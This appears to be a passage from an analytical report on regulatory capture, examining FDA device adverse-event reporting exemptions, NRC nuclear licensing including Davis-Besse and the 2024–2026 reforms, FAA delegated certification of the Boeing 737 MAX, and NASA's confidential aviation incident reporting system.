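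In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but promised to spare drug and device reviewers. If experienced reviewers left anyway, Carpenter's argument about turnover implies that little-known applicants would lose most.

### The lighter route for devices

Many medical devices reach the market with much less evidence than a new drug. Under 510(k) clearance, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *From "academic success" to "commercial success"*, a review of how devices reach the market, gives the clearance time as 6 to 12 months. By contrast, Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, examined 27 innovative devices that the FDA approved after priority review and found that their main trials lasted a median of three years.

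Clearance makes entry easier for imitators, because an incumbent's product serves as the standard that a newcomer must match. According to *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation*, the economist Ariel Stern found that approval for the first company with a new type of device took about 34 percent longer than for the next company, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Regulators can publish guidance once they have worked through the first case, so the finding supports the idea that they learn and counts against the idea that they protect the first entrant.

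A device that reached the market with little clinical evidence needs closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* gives a total of more than two million reports a year. Doctors and researchers can search many of these reports in a public database called MAUDE.

### The reports that surgeons could not see

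In 2016 companies filed 84 public reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. They also sent the FDA nearly 10,000 malfunction reports that the public could not see, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. One surgeon had a stapler lock up during an operation, searched the public database, and found nothing.

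The companies were using the alternative summary reporting programme, which let them send the FDA a periodic spreadsheet of familiar problems instead of individual reports. In the 1990s, scandals over unreported device problems had led to criminal penalties for manufacturers, and an FDA team of about 15 then received thousands of reports a month. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, recalled that many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". He proposed the spreadsheets to the agency's lawyers and to manufacturers. At first the FDA published the list of exempted devices, which was short. By 2019 it had exempted about 100 devices and declined to give a complete list. Robert Califf, deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, had never heard of the programme.

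Brennan (2019) explains in *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* that the FDA intended the programme for well-understood problems and excluded most deaths. But the FDA also created other exemptions with wider limits. One let makers of pelvic mesh attach as many as 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits to a single public report. Another, which the FDA introduced without public notice, let companies summarise deaths recorded in medical societies' registries. Edwards Lifesciences used it for more than 1,800 deaths of patients with one type of heart valve.

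The secrecy also affected competition. Medtronic, described as the market leader in staplers, used exemptions until July 2017, while Ethicon, the other major maker, said it had not. Surgeons comparing the two in the public database would have seen a more complete record of Ethicon's problems than of Medtronic's. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports when persuading a doctor to switch products. A disclosure rule with private exemptions can therefore give a company an advantage over competitors without keeping them out of the market.

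The hidden figures don't show how dangerous staplers were, because a report records a suspected problem, which the surgeon may have caused, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many operations went well. Even so, a surgeon who knew of 10,000 reports would estimate the danger very differently from one who knew of 84.

### Convenience or corrosive capture?

Administrative convenience explains the spreadsheets well, but not why the FDA kept them secret, because a summary can save reviewers' time and still be public. The FDA came to the same view in 2017, when it began to require a public "companion" report (Lenz, 2019, *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*). For nearly two decades, the old system had given doctors less information than they needed, even though an easy alternative was available. That is good evidence that practice had moved away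 from the public interest and towards the manufacturers'.

Evidence that the manufacturers caused the shift is weaker. ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists, describes the programme as "championed by the industry" in *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports*, and companies had to ask for each exemption. But Kessler said he had proposed the programme, and asking for less paperwork is different from asking for secrecy. Corrosive capture is a plausible explanation for the programme's growth and survival, but the record doesn't prove it.

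The FDA's response to publication suggests that secrecy had mattered. The agency received more than 5,100 stapler reports in the programme's first 28 months, but it began a safety review of staplers only after the KFF Health News investigation appeared in March 2019. An advisory panel soon recommended putting them in a higher-risk class, and the FDA did so in 2021. In June 2019 the agency ended the programme, revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and released the old reports. MedTech Dive counted 108 exemptions since 1997. The released data included nearly half a million reports on breast implants, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. The FDA had the evidence on staplers but acted on it only after it became public. This is consistent with Laffont and Tirole's model, in which an agency can do a firm a favour by hiding what it knows.

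Summary reporting continues in a more open form. The FDA tested a voluntary programme in 2015 and made it permanent after negotiating device user fees with the industry (Al-Faruque, 2022, *FDA aims to clarify device malfunction summary reporting requirements*). Manufacturers of more than 5,600 types of device were eligible at the start. Under the rules in force in 2026, a company files a separate summary for each combination of brand, model and type of problem (FDA, *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*). Each summary gives the number of malfunctions and appears in the public database. Companies must still report every death and serious injury individually.

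## Nuclear power licensing in the United States

Building or running a commercial power reactor in the United States requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can also order a working plant to shut down. Some critics say the agency defers to the utilities that own reactors, and others say it makes new reactors almost impossible to build. Both could be right, since a regulator may be lenient with plants it has overseen for decades and wary of unfamiliar designs. Strict rules may also burden the utilities as much as anyone, in which case protecting them from competitors would do little to explain the rules.

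### Separating the promoter from the regulator

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, so an official who delayed a licence also delayed a programme the agency was meant to advance. Congress split the agency in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while promotion and research went to a body that soon became part of the Department of Energy. According to Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, the aim was to avoid a conflict of interest. The president appoints the NRC's five commissioners for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them.

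### What a licence covers and costs

A company can first obtain a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for a combined licence that covers both, using a design or site the NRC has already approved. The operating licence sets safety limits, required tests and the conditions under which the plant must shut down. It lasts 40 years, and the NRC can renew it. The agency keeps inspectors at every working plant, but by law the operator is mainly responsible for safety.

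Licensing reviews have taken years. The combined licence for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about four years, from 2008 to 2012, and the first commercial permit in decades for an advanced design took about two.

Applicants pay the NRC by the hour for the staff time spent on their reviews. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the rate at $337 an hour, or $154 for applicants with advanced reactors. A 30,000-hour review would cost $10.1 million at the full rate and $4.6 million at the reduced one.

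The NRC's fee system gives it little reason to prolong reviews, although President Trump suggested in a 2025 executive order that the agency had used slow reviews to maximise its fees. Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the agency must recover nearly all of it, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. It collects hourly fees first and makes up the rest with annual fees on existing licence holders. A longer review therefore moves part of the bill from existing plants to the applicant without enlarging the budget, so incumbents gain slightly from slow reviews but the NRC does not.

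### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

The best-known evidence that the NRC is too close to operators comes from Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant run by FirstEnergy. A reactor's vessel head is a steel lid about six inches thick, with dozens of nozzles passing through it. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if the water leaks. In early 2001, staff at another plant found cracks running around its nozzles. A nozzle that cracked all the way around could shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. In August, the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which meant shutting down, or to explain why they could safely wait.

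By November, the operators of ten of the twelve plants at highest risk had inspected them or agreed to do so by the deadline, and the NRC gave another plant 19 more days. FirstEnergy wanted to delay inspecting Davis-Besse until it refuelled the plant at the end of March. NRC staff rejected the company's evidence, partly because its photographs of the reactor lid were too poor. Inspections had already found cracks at all six other plants of similar design. The staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year, and the agency's lawyers did not object.

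According to the NRC's Inspector General (2002), the agency's internal watchdog, a senior manager then phoned FirstEnergy's president, told him about the order and asked whether the company could offer anything to avert it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February and to run the reactor slightly cooler until then, among other measures. At a staff meeting the next day, three people voted to go ahead with the order. The official in charge then asked the narrower question of whether a nozzle failure or other serious event was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed it was not. The NRC accepted the offer, although its staff acknowledged that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles.

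After the shutdown, workers found a cavity about five inches long that went through the steel of the lid. Only a stainless steel lining, three-eighths of an inch thick and not designed to hold pressure, was keeping the water in.

The Inspector General concluded that the delay was due "in large part" to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The commissioners unanimously rejected most of the report. In their reply (NRC, 2003), they argued that staff had agreed to the delay only after concluding that it was safe, and that the agency had always been willing to consider a justified delay. The cracks had turned out no worse than the staff predicted, and the staff had not known about the corrosion.

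GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC's process for deciding whether to close a plant lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance for such decisions, so it used its guidance on license amendments, did not always follow it, and gave no written rationale for about a year. It underestimated the risk, and even that estimate exceeded the level it generally accepts. Because the NRC documented so little, GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

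The Davis-Besse delay meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The draft order recorded what officials thought safety required, and they withdrew it after FirstEnergy openly pressed them about the order's costs. But a single six-week compromise does not show a consistent or repeated shift. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, had collected earlier examples, including inspectors who told the Inspector General that they had been discouraged from finding violations. POGO chose its examples to make a case, but they suggest that Davis-Besse was not the first. The delay can also be explained without improper influence, because reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" was one of the NRC's official goals.

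The years before the six-week delay probably mattered more than the delay itself. The corrosion had likely been under way for several years, during which NRC inspectors saw boric acid on the lid and in clogged air monitors without understanding what it meant. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Carpenter's model of the FDA describes how a regulator comes to trust companies it knows, and Davis-Besse shows the harm that can result when that trust is misplaced. The NRC did not protect the company afterwards. It fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, then the largest fine in its history, and the plant stayed shut for two years.

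### Reactors from newer firms

The NRC wrote most of its rules for large reactors cooled with ordinary water, and some of them are a poor fit for other designs. ProPublica, which investigated the agency in 2026, cites minimum fence heights for a reactor buried underground and staffing rules for a cluster of small reactors.

| Company | Request | Applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale | Approval of a small water-cooled design | End of 2016 | Approved in January 2023 |
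| Oklo | Licence to build and run a small reactor | March 2020 | Refused in January 2022 |
| Kairos Power | Permit to build a test reactor | Autumn 2021 | Granted in December 2023 |
| TerraPower | Permit to build a commercial reactor | March 2024 | Granted in early 2026 |

The NRC denied Oklo's application because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety equipment, but it left Oklo free to apply again. The applications differ too much to compare review times strictly, and firms that gave up before applying are not counted. Still, newcomers can win approval, and the later permits took about two years rather than six.

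A licence has also not guaranteed that a reactor would be built. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) repeats a claim that only two nuclear plants have been approved under the earlier framework since 1989, but that appears to be the number of reactors completed. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors at eight sites, and the owners finished two of them, both at Vogtle. In South Carolina the owners abandoned two half-built, fully licensed reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. NuScale's first customers, a group of towns in and around Utah, cancelled their project in 2023 when the expected price of the power rose.

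Existing nuclear operators would also gain little by keeping start-ups out. Gas, wind and solar plants compete to sell the same electricity, so a shortage of new reactors does little to raise its price. Some operators are potential partners of the new firms. Sludge's *DOGE Operative Behind Nuclear Safety Rollbacks Sat on Industry-Backed VC Board* (2026) reports that Evergy, which runs a nuclear plant in Kansas, is working on partnerships with at least two reactor start-ups. (DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.)

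### What the rules cost existing plants

About a dozen American reactors closed in the years before 2025 as they struggled to compete with cheap gas, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. One was the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where another had partly melted down in 1979. The closures are evidence against the view that licensing gave incumbents a rent, because a rent should have made owning a reactor a good business.

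Existing licence holders pay about three-quarters of the money the NRC collects. For 2026, the NRC proposed an annual fee of about $5.6 million per reactor. A 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90 percent of the time and sells power at $30 a megawatt-hour would have revenue of about $237 million a year, and the fee would be a little over 2 percent of that. The security, maintenance and upgrades that the rules require cost more than the fee, but that cost is hard to separate from what a careful owner would spend anyway.

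Utilities could once pass most of the cost of strict rules on to customers through regulated prices, even the cost of a forced shutdown. As states opened electricity to competition starting in the 1990s, shareholders bore more of the cost. This gave incumbents a stronger reason to want lighter rules.

Construction costs are weaker evidence about licensing. The new Vogtle reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC now thinks some design changes that needed its approval at Vogtle may not have mattered for safety, and that more flexibility could reduce delays. But Westinghouse, the reactors' designer and main contractor, also went bankrupt during construction. The rules explain some of the overrun, but one project is not enough to determine how much.

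The record therefore gives little support to entry-barrier capture. The rules burden incumbents as well as newcomers, and the incumbents' clearest interest is in lighter enforcement, so corrosive capture is the more plausible danger.

### Public event reports and private peer reviews

Operators must also phone the NRC within hours of a serious event and usually file a written report within 60 days. The NRC publishes both. NRC's *News and Correspondence for 2003* lists such reports from Davis-Besse, including one about a false electrical trip that disabled a containment spray pump. Plants send the NRC figures on their safety performance, which it uses alongside its inspections. But operators can report only problems they have recognised, and FirstEnergy had misjudged where the boric acid on Davis-Besse's reactor lid was coming from.

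After the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities set up a second, private inspection system, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends teams, which include staff from other plants, to examine each plant every few years. The team gives its findings and a rating to the plant's managers. NRC staff can see the results under an agreement with the institute, but the public cannot. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold from the public safety reports that the institute had given it voluntarily.

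Because industry peer reviews are confidential, plant staff may speak more freely about mistakes. Utilities also have a strong reason to police one another, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. The industry's insurer considers the review ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs money. But outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers are strict, and the NRC cannot easily use their findings in public. Peer review can supplement inspection, but if the NRC cut its own inspections because of it, the agency would be relying on evidence the public cannot see.

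### New rules from 2024 to 2026

Members of both parties pushed for faster licensing. Environmentalists wanted power without carbon emissions, and defence hawks wanted more domestic energy. President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act in July 2024. It reduced hourly fees for advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy.

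President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. It directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and for the continued operation of existing ones within 12, and to cap its fees. It also directed the agency to reconsider its radiation standards and to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, attended the signing and blamed regulatory delay for the industry's problems.

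Start-ups were more directly involved. Documents seen by ProPublica show that leaders of many new nuclear companies received drafts of Trump's nuclear orders and could suggest edits. This is unusually good evidence of influence, though it does not show which edits were adopted. One start-up, Valar Atomics, had joined a lawsuit to remove reactors like its own from the NRC's authority. Stigler expected established firms to seek control of entry, but here new firms were asking the government to loosen entry controls.

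The main rules that followed in 2026 were:

- In March the NRC finished Part 53, an optional licensing route for any type of reactor that relies more on calculated risk and less on detailed prescriptions.
- In June it capped the fees for many reviews.
- In July it proposed 17 changes to reactor licensing in one package. It also proposed to drop the duty to keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable", while keeping fixed dose limits. A third proposal would let applicants prepare their own environmental documents, a form of delegated approval.
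- In October it allowed applicants to reuse safety data from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments had tested. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* lists Valar among the supporters and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a safety advocacy group, among the critics.
- In November it set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. It also narrowed the work of its expert advisory committee on reactor safety, a change due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

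Critics won some changes. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped a plan to limit who could represent opponents at hearings. The NRC also added to the October rule a statement that safety standards would stay the same.

Existing plants may gain most from a change to inspections. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026) cites an internal NRC document that proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40 percent while keeping the inspectors based at the plants. Davis-Besse is a warning about such cuts, because the NRC was inspecting that plant less when it missed the corrosion. But fewer hours need not weaken safety if the agency drops only checks that find little.

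The larger change is that the White House has gained more control over the NRC. Since 2025 the NRC has had to send its significant draft rules to the White House, and the president settles any disagreements. Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. Energy Department officials now sit on the committee that steers the NRC's reforms, which weakens the separation Congress created in 1974. One of them, Seth Cohen, told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records ProPublica reviewed. The NRC has also lost experienced staff. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) quotes a commissioner who counted 510 departures and 59 arrivals in 16 months.

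The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency remains independent and will not rubber-stamp other departments' work, but that independence does not mean isolation. Some supporters of nuclear power worry that the NRC's independence has been undermined, including Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favours faster licensing.

White House control differs from industry control. In 2025 and early 2026, for example, White House review held up a draft rule on fusion power for more than six months after the commissioners were ready to publish it. But a company that wants a weaker rule can now ask for it from political officials who also want rapid construction and can overrule the commissioners. Draft rules become public only after the NRC and the White House have agreed on them, so outsiders cannot tell which changes came from safety staff and which came from companies.

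## Aircraft certification and confidential incident reporting

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves most of the work of reviewing airliner designs to the manufacturers' employees, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own staff review reactor designs. Under the FAA's system, called delegated certification, a regulator lets an applicant's staff make some of the findings that approval requires. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners approved in this way crashed in 2018 and 2019, a congressional inquiry blamed regulatory capture. The aviation industry also sends more than 100,000 confidential reports of mistakes and near misses a year to NASA, which has no power to license airliners or punish pilots.

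### Why manufacturers' employees certify aircraft

An airliner needs three kinds of approval.

- A type certificate confirms that the design meets the FAA's safety standards.
- A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can repeatedly build aircraft to that design.
- An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate.

None of them limits the number of companies in the market, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's route certificates did. But the system favours companies with old designs. A manufacturer that updates an existing aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate, and parts of the design may then meet older standards. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967.

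According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA let Boeing leave out a system, common in new designs since 1982, that helps pilots prioritize simultaneous warnings. Boeing had argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. A new manufacturer has no old design to amend, so it could not have used this argument. The cost of developing an airliner probably keeps out far more rivals than this exception does.

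The FAA has delegated certification work to industry for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. Under the current programme, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a unit inside a company. The unit's members, known during the Boeing 737 MAX's approval as authorised representatives, are paid by the company but act for the FAA when they find that a design complies with the rules. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

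The practical case for delegation is strong. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* that the FAA's Boeing office had 47 staff, while Boeing's unit had 1,500. To do all the work itself, the FAA would need many more engineers and would probably have to hire them from the manufacturers. Airline safety also improved greatly while delegation grew, and American carriers had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

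The programme was meant to leave well-understood, low-risk designs to companies so that the FAA could concentrate on novel or safety-critical ones. But the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify which changes to an older model were significant. If a company played down a new system, the FAA might never look at it closely enough to notice.

### The software on the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

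Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which costs airlines money. Southwest Airlines, a major customer, had demanded this. An important new flight-control system could have prompted the FAA to require the training.

The House committee's findings and the Inspector General's, reported by Gates and by the newspaper The Columbian, show how the approval proceeded.

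| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation | Staff apparently do not hear about the test |
| June 2013 | Staff agree to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system | Early briefings on MCAS give few details |
| Late 2013 | Boeing is responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans | The FAA keeps the other 59 |
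| March 2016 | Managers extend MCAS to lower speeds and give it more power over the tail | An official who does not know of the change lets Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual |
| Summer 2016 | Boeing's briefings mention the change but minimise it | Test pilots know about the change, but key safety engineers do not |
| November 2016 | Boeing is responsible for 79 of 91 plans | The FAA keeps 12 |
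| March 2017 | Boeing is responsible for all 91 plans | The FAA certifies the aircraft |

According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but late in the process handed final approval back to Boeing. The FAA engineer who recommended this did not know that Boeing had made the system more powerful.

Boeing's safety analysis relied on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds if a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. In 2016, Boeing's revised assessment concluded that a response slower than 10 seconds would be catastrophic because the pilot could not regain control, but Boeing did not submit that assessment to the FAA. According to AIN (2020), an aviation news service, the company's engineers let MCAS depend on a single sensor because the safety analysis had not rated the system-level risk as catastrophic. The assumption about reaction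 time therefore helped to justify a design in which the failure of one sensor could require a fast response.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA's certification engineers analysed the system in detail only after the crash, and several said they had not had a full picture of it before. That December the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a redesign that the company planned to finish in April 2019. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

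### Capture, lack of expertise or deception?

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It faulted weak guidance on new technology in old models, poor communication, and a Boeing unit whose members were not independent enough. The House committee's Democratic staff went further and called the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Republican members called the staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of the redesigned MAX.

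Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving regulatory capture starts with what the public interest required. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting administrator, described this in 2019 when he told Congress that the FAA should stay directly involved with novel and safety-critical designs. MCAS was both, but the FAA delegated its approval to Boeing, so practice had moved away from that aim. It is harder to show how far Boeing caused this shift.

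Deception explains much of what happened next, and the FAA can't have chosen to overlook a danger for Boeing's sake if it didn't know about it. According to the minutes of the June 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring a "greater certification and training impact", and an authorised representative agreed with the plan to play it down. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides on pilot training. A jury later acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

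Deception was only part of the cause. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the engineers reviewing its safety did not. The House committee also noted that Boeing broke no rule by withholding some information, such as the 2012 simulator result.

The deception worked because the FAA depended on Boeing's employees to tell it what mattered. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm must reward the agency for its silence, but under delegated certification the person who holds the information already works for the firm. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not tell the FAA. An internal Boeing survey that year found 39 percent of the representatives who responded had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Inspector General's 2020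 review also cited undue pressure at Boeing, though none of the cases it described related directly to the MAX.

Industry also helped design this arrangement. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to work with industry on improving certification. An FAA manager and a Boeing employee then led the committee that advised the agency, and the FAA used the committee's recommendations to expand delegation. Unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors objected. This is clear evidence of influence, but the manufacturers argued their case openly and had good practical reasons.

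Two other decisions provide better evidence of corrosive capture. FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing on rudder cable protection for the MAX and lightning protection for the 787. In a 2020 staff survey, 56 percent of employees in the FAA's certification service thought that outside influence was affecting safety. However, managers sometimes have good reason to overrule specialists, and Yackee's finding that losers are more likely to allege capture may also apply to overruled engineers.

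The approval of MCAS is therefore better described as deception of a regulator that had given up much of its ability to check what it was told. The overruling of experts suggests that there was also some capture within the agency, but two decisions and a survey are not enough to prove a consistent shift.

### Boeing's powers after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its main provisions respond directly to the MAX.

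- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour behind a critical system before it delegates findings on that system.
- The FAA must approve new members of a company's certification unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work face fines.

The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then, and lobbied for an exemption. Congress exempted both models on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

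The FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post, reports that FAA officials tried to return this power in August 2023. The Inspector General found that the officials had used no objective criteria, and that the decision on the 787 rested on three inspections.

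In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA capped production of the MAX, and Fortune (2025) reports that the agency sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations around that time. In October 2024, the Inspector General judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories ineffective in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024).

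The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years in May 2025. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. FAA (2026) reports that eight months of data showed comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and Boeing regained the power to issue them for all aircraft of both types on 20 July 2026.

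Alternating weeks was a better test than the three inspections of 2023 because the same factories were building the same aircraft throughout. But everyone knew whose week it was, and Boeing's inspectors may have been more careful while the FAA was comparing them with its own. The test also covered only whether finished aircraft matched the approved design. The MCAS flaw was in the design, so the results are little evidence of whether Boeing's staff should approve designs.

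### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, which had no established way to warn other airlines (NASA 2021).

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the system would not work if the FAA received the reports. NASA took over that role, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds and NASA runs, opened in April 1976.

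Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone crews can all report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report.

1. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send a warning, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
2. An analyst may phone the reporter for more detail.
3. NASA cuts off the strip that carries the reporter's name and address, stamps it with the date and returns it. It keeps no copy.
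4. Analysts remove other identifying details, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

The returned strip proves that the reporter filed. If the FAA finds that the person broke a rule, it will not fine them or suspend their licence, provided that they reported within 10 days, the violation was accidental, and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. The FAA's *Business Rules* says that NASA passes reports of accidents to investigators and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department.

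NASA had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year, and had sent out 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Many of the resulting changes are small. In 2023 Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move an X painted on closed pavement because pilots found the X hard to see in bad weather. The FAA promised to correct a chart after a report showed that pilots and controllers had different directions for the same holding pattern.

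### What a reporting system cannot offer or compel

An airline or manufacturer has little reason to capture this system. NASA cannot approve a company's aircraft, delay a rival's or cancel inspections. Protection from penalties follows fixed conditions that the FAA wrote, so NASA analysts cannot grant it as a favour. NASA also removes names from the reports, which leaves analysts with less to hide on anyone's behalf.

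The pilots' union helped shape the incident reporting system, and the union's members gained protection from punishment. The FAA had received none of the incident information without that protection, so the protection does not look like a concession to a private interest. The system's dependence on FAA money is a more plausible weakness, because the FAA could cut the budget if it disliked the reports.

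Voluntary reports cannot measure how often something goes wrong. Suppose two airports each handle 100,000 landings a year. At the first, crews make 50 wrong turns and report 40. At the second, they make 100 and report 30. The second airport has twice the rate of wrong turns but appears safer. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports fell to 65,656 in 2020, when far fewer people were flying. The prospect of avoiding a penalty also encourages people to report some mistakes more than others. The encyclopaedia article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people have often treated the data as statistically valid when it is not.

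No one is required to act on a report. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, a captain reported to the system that the MAX's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". NASA could pass on the complaint, but only the FAA could ground the aircraft or order Boeing to change it.

### Independent accident investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could judge the department's agencies independently. Operators must report accidents to the board immediately, and it can demand documents and testimony. Because reporting is compulsory and airliner crashes are hard to conceal, accident figures can be used to calculate reliable rates, unlike voluntary incident reports.

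Like NASA's system, the board issues no licences and imposes no fines on manufacturers or airlines, so a company cannot win approval or a lighter penalty by influencing it. But it depends on industry for knowledge. Manufacturers and airlines join its investigations as parties and supply specialists, though the board's own staff write the analysis.

Because it is independent, the National Transportation Safety Board has been able to criticise the FAA as well as Boeing. After batteries caught fire on 787s in 2013, it faulted the FAA for missing the design flaw during certification. After the 2024 panel blowout on a 737 MAX, it blamed Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers and the FAA's ineffective oversight. But the board can only recommend changes. The Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days and may refuse them. After the board's criticism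 of the 787's certification, the FAA went on to delegate most of the MAX's certification to Boeing.

The National Transportation Safety Board usually has to wait for an accident or a serious incident before it investigates. In September 2019, after 346 people had died in two 737 MAX crashes, it urged the FAA to re-examine the assumptions manufacturers make about how pilots respond to several alarms at once. Those assumptions were the weakness in Boeing's analysis of MCAS.

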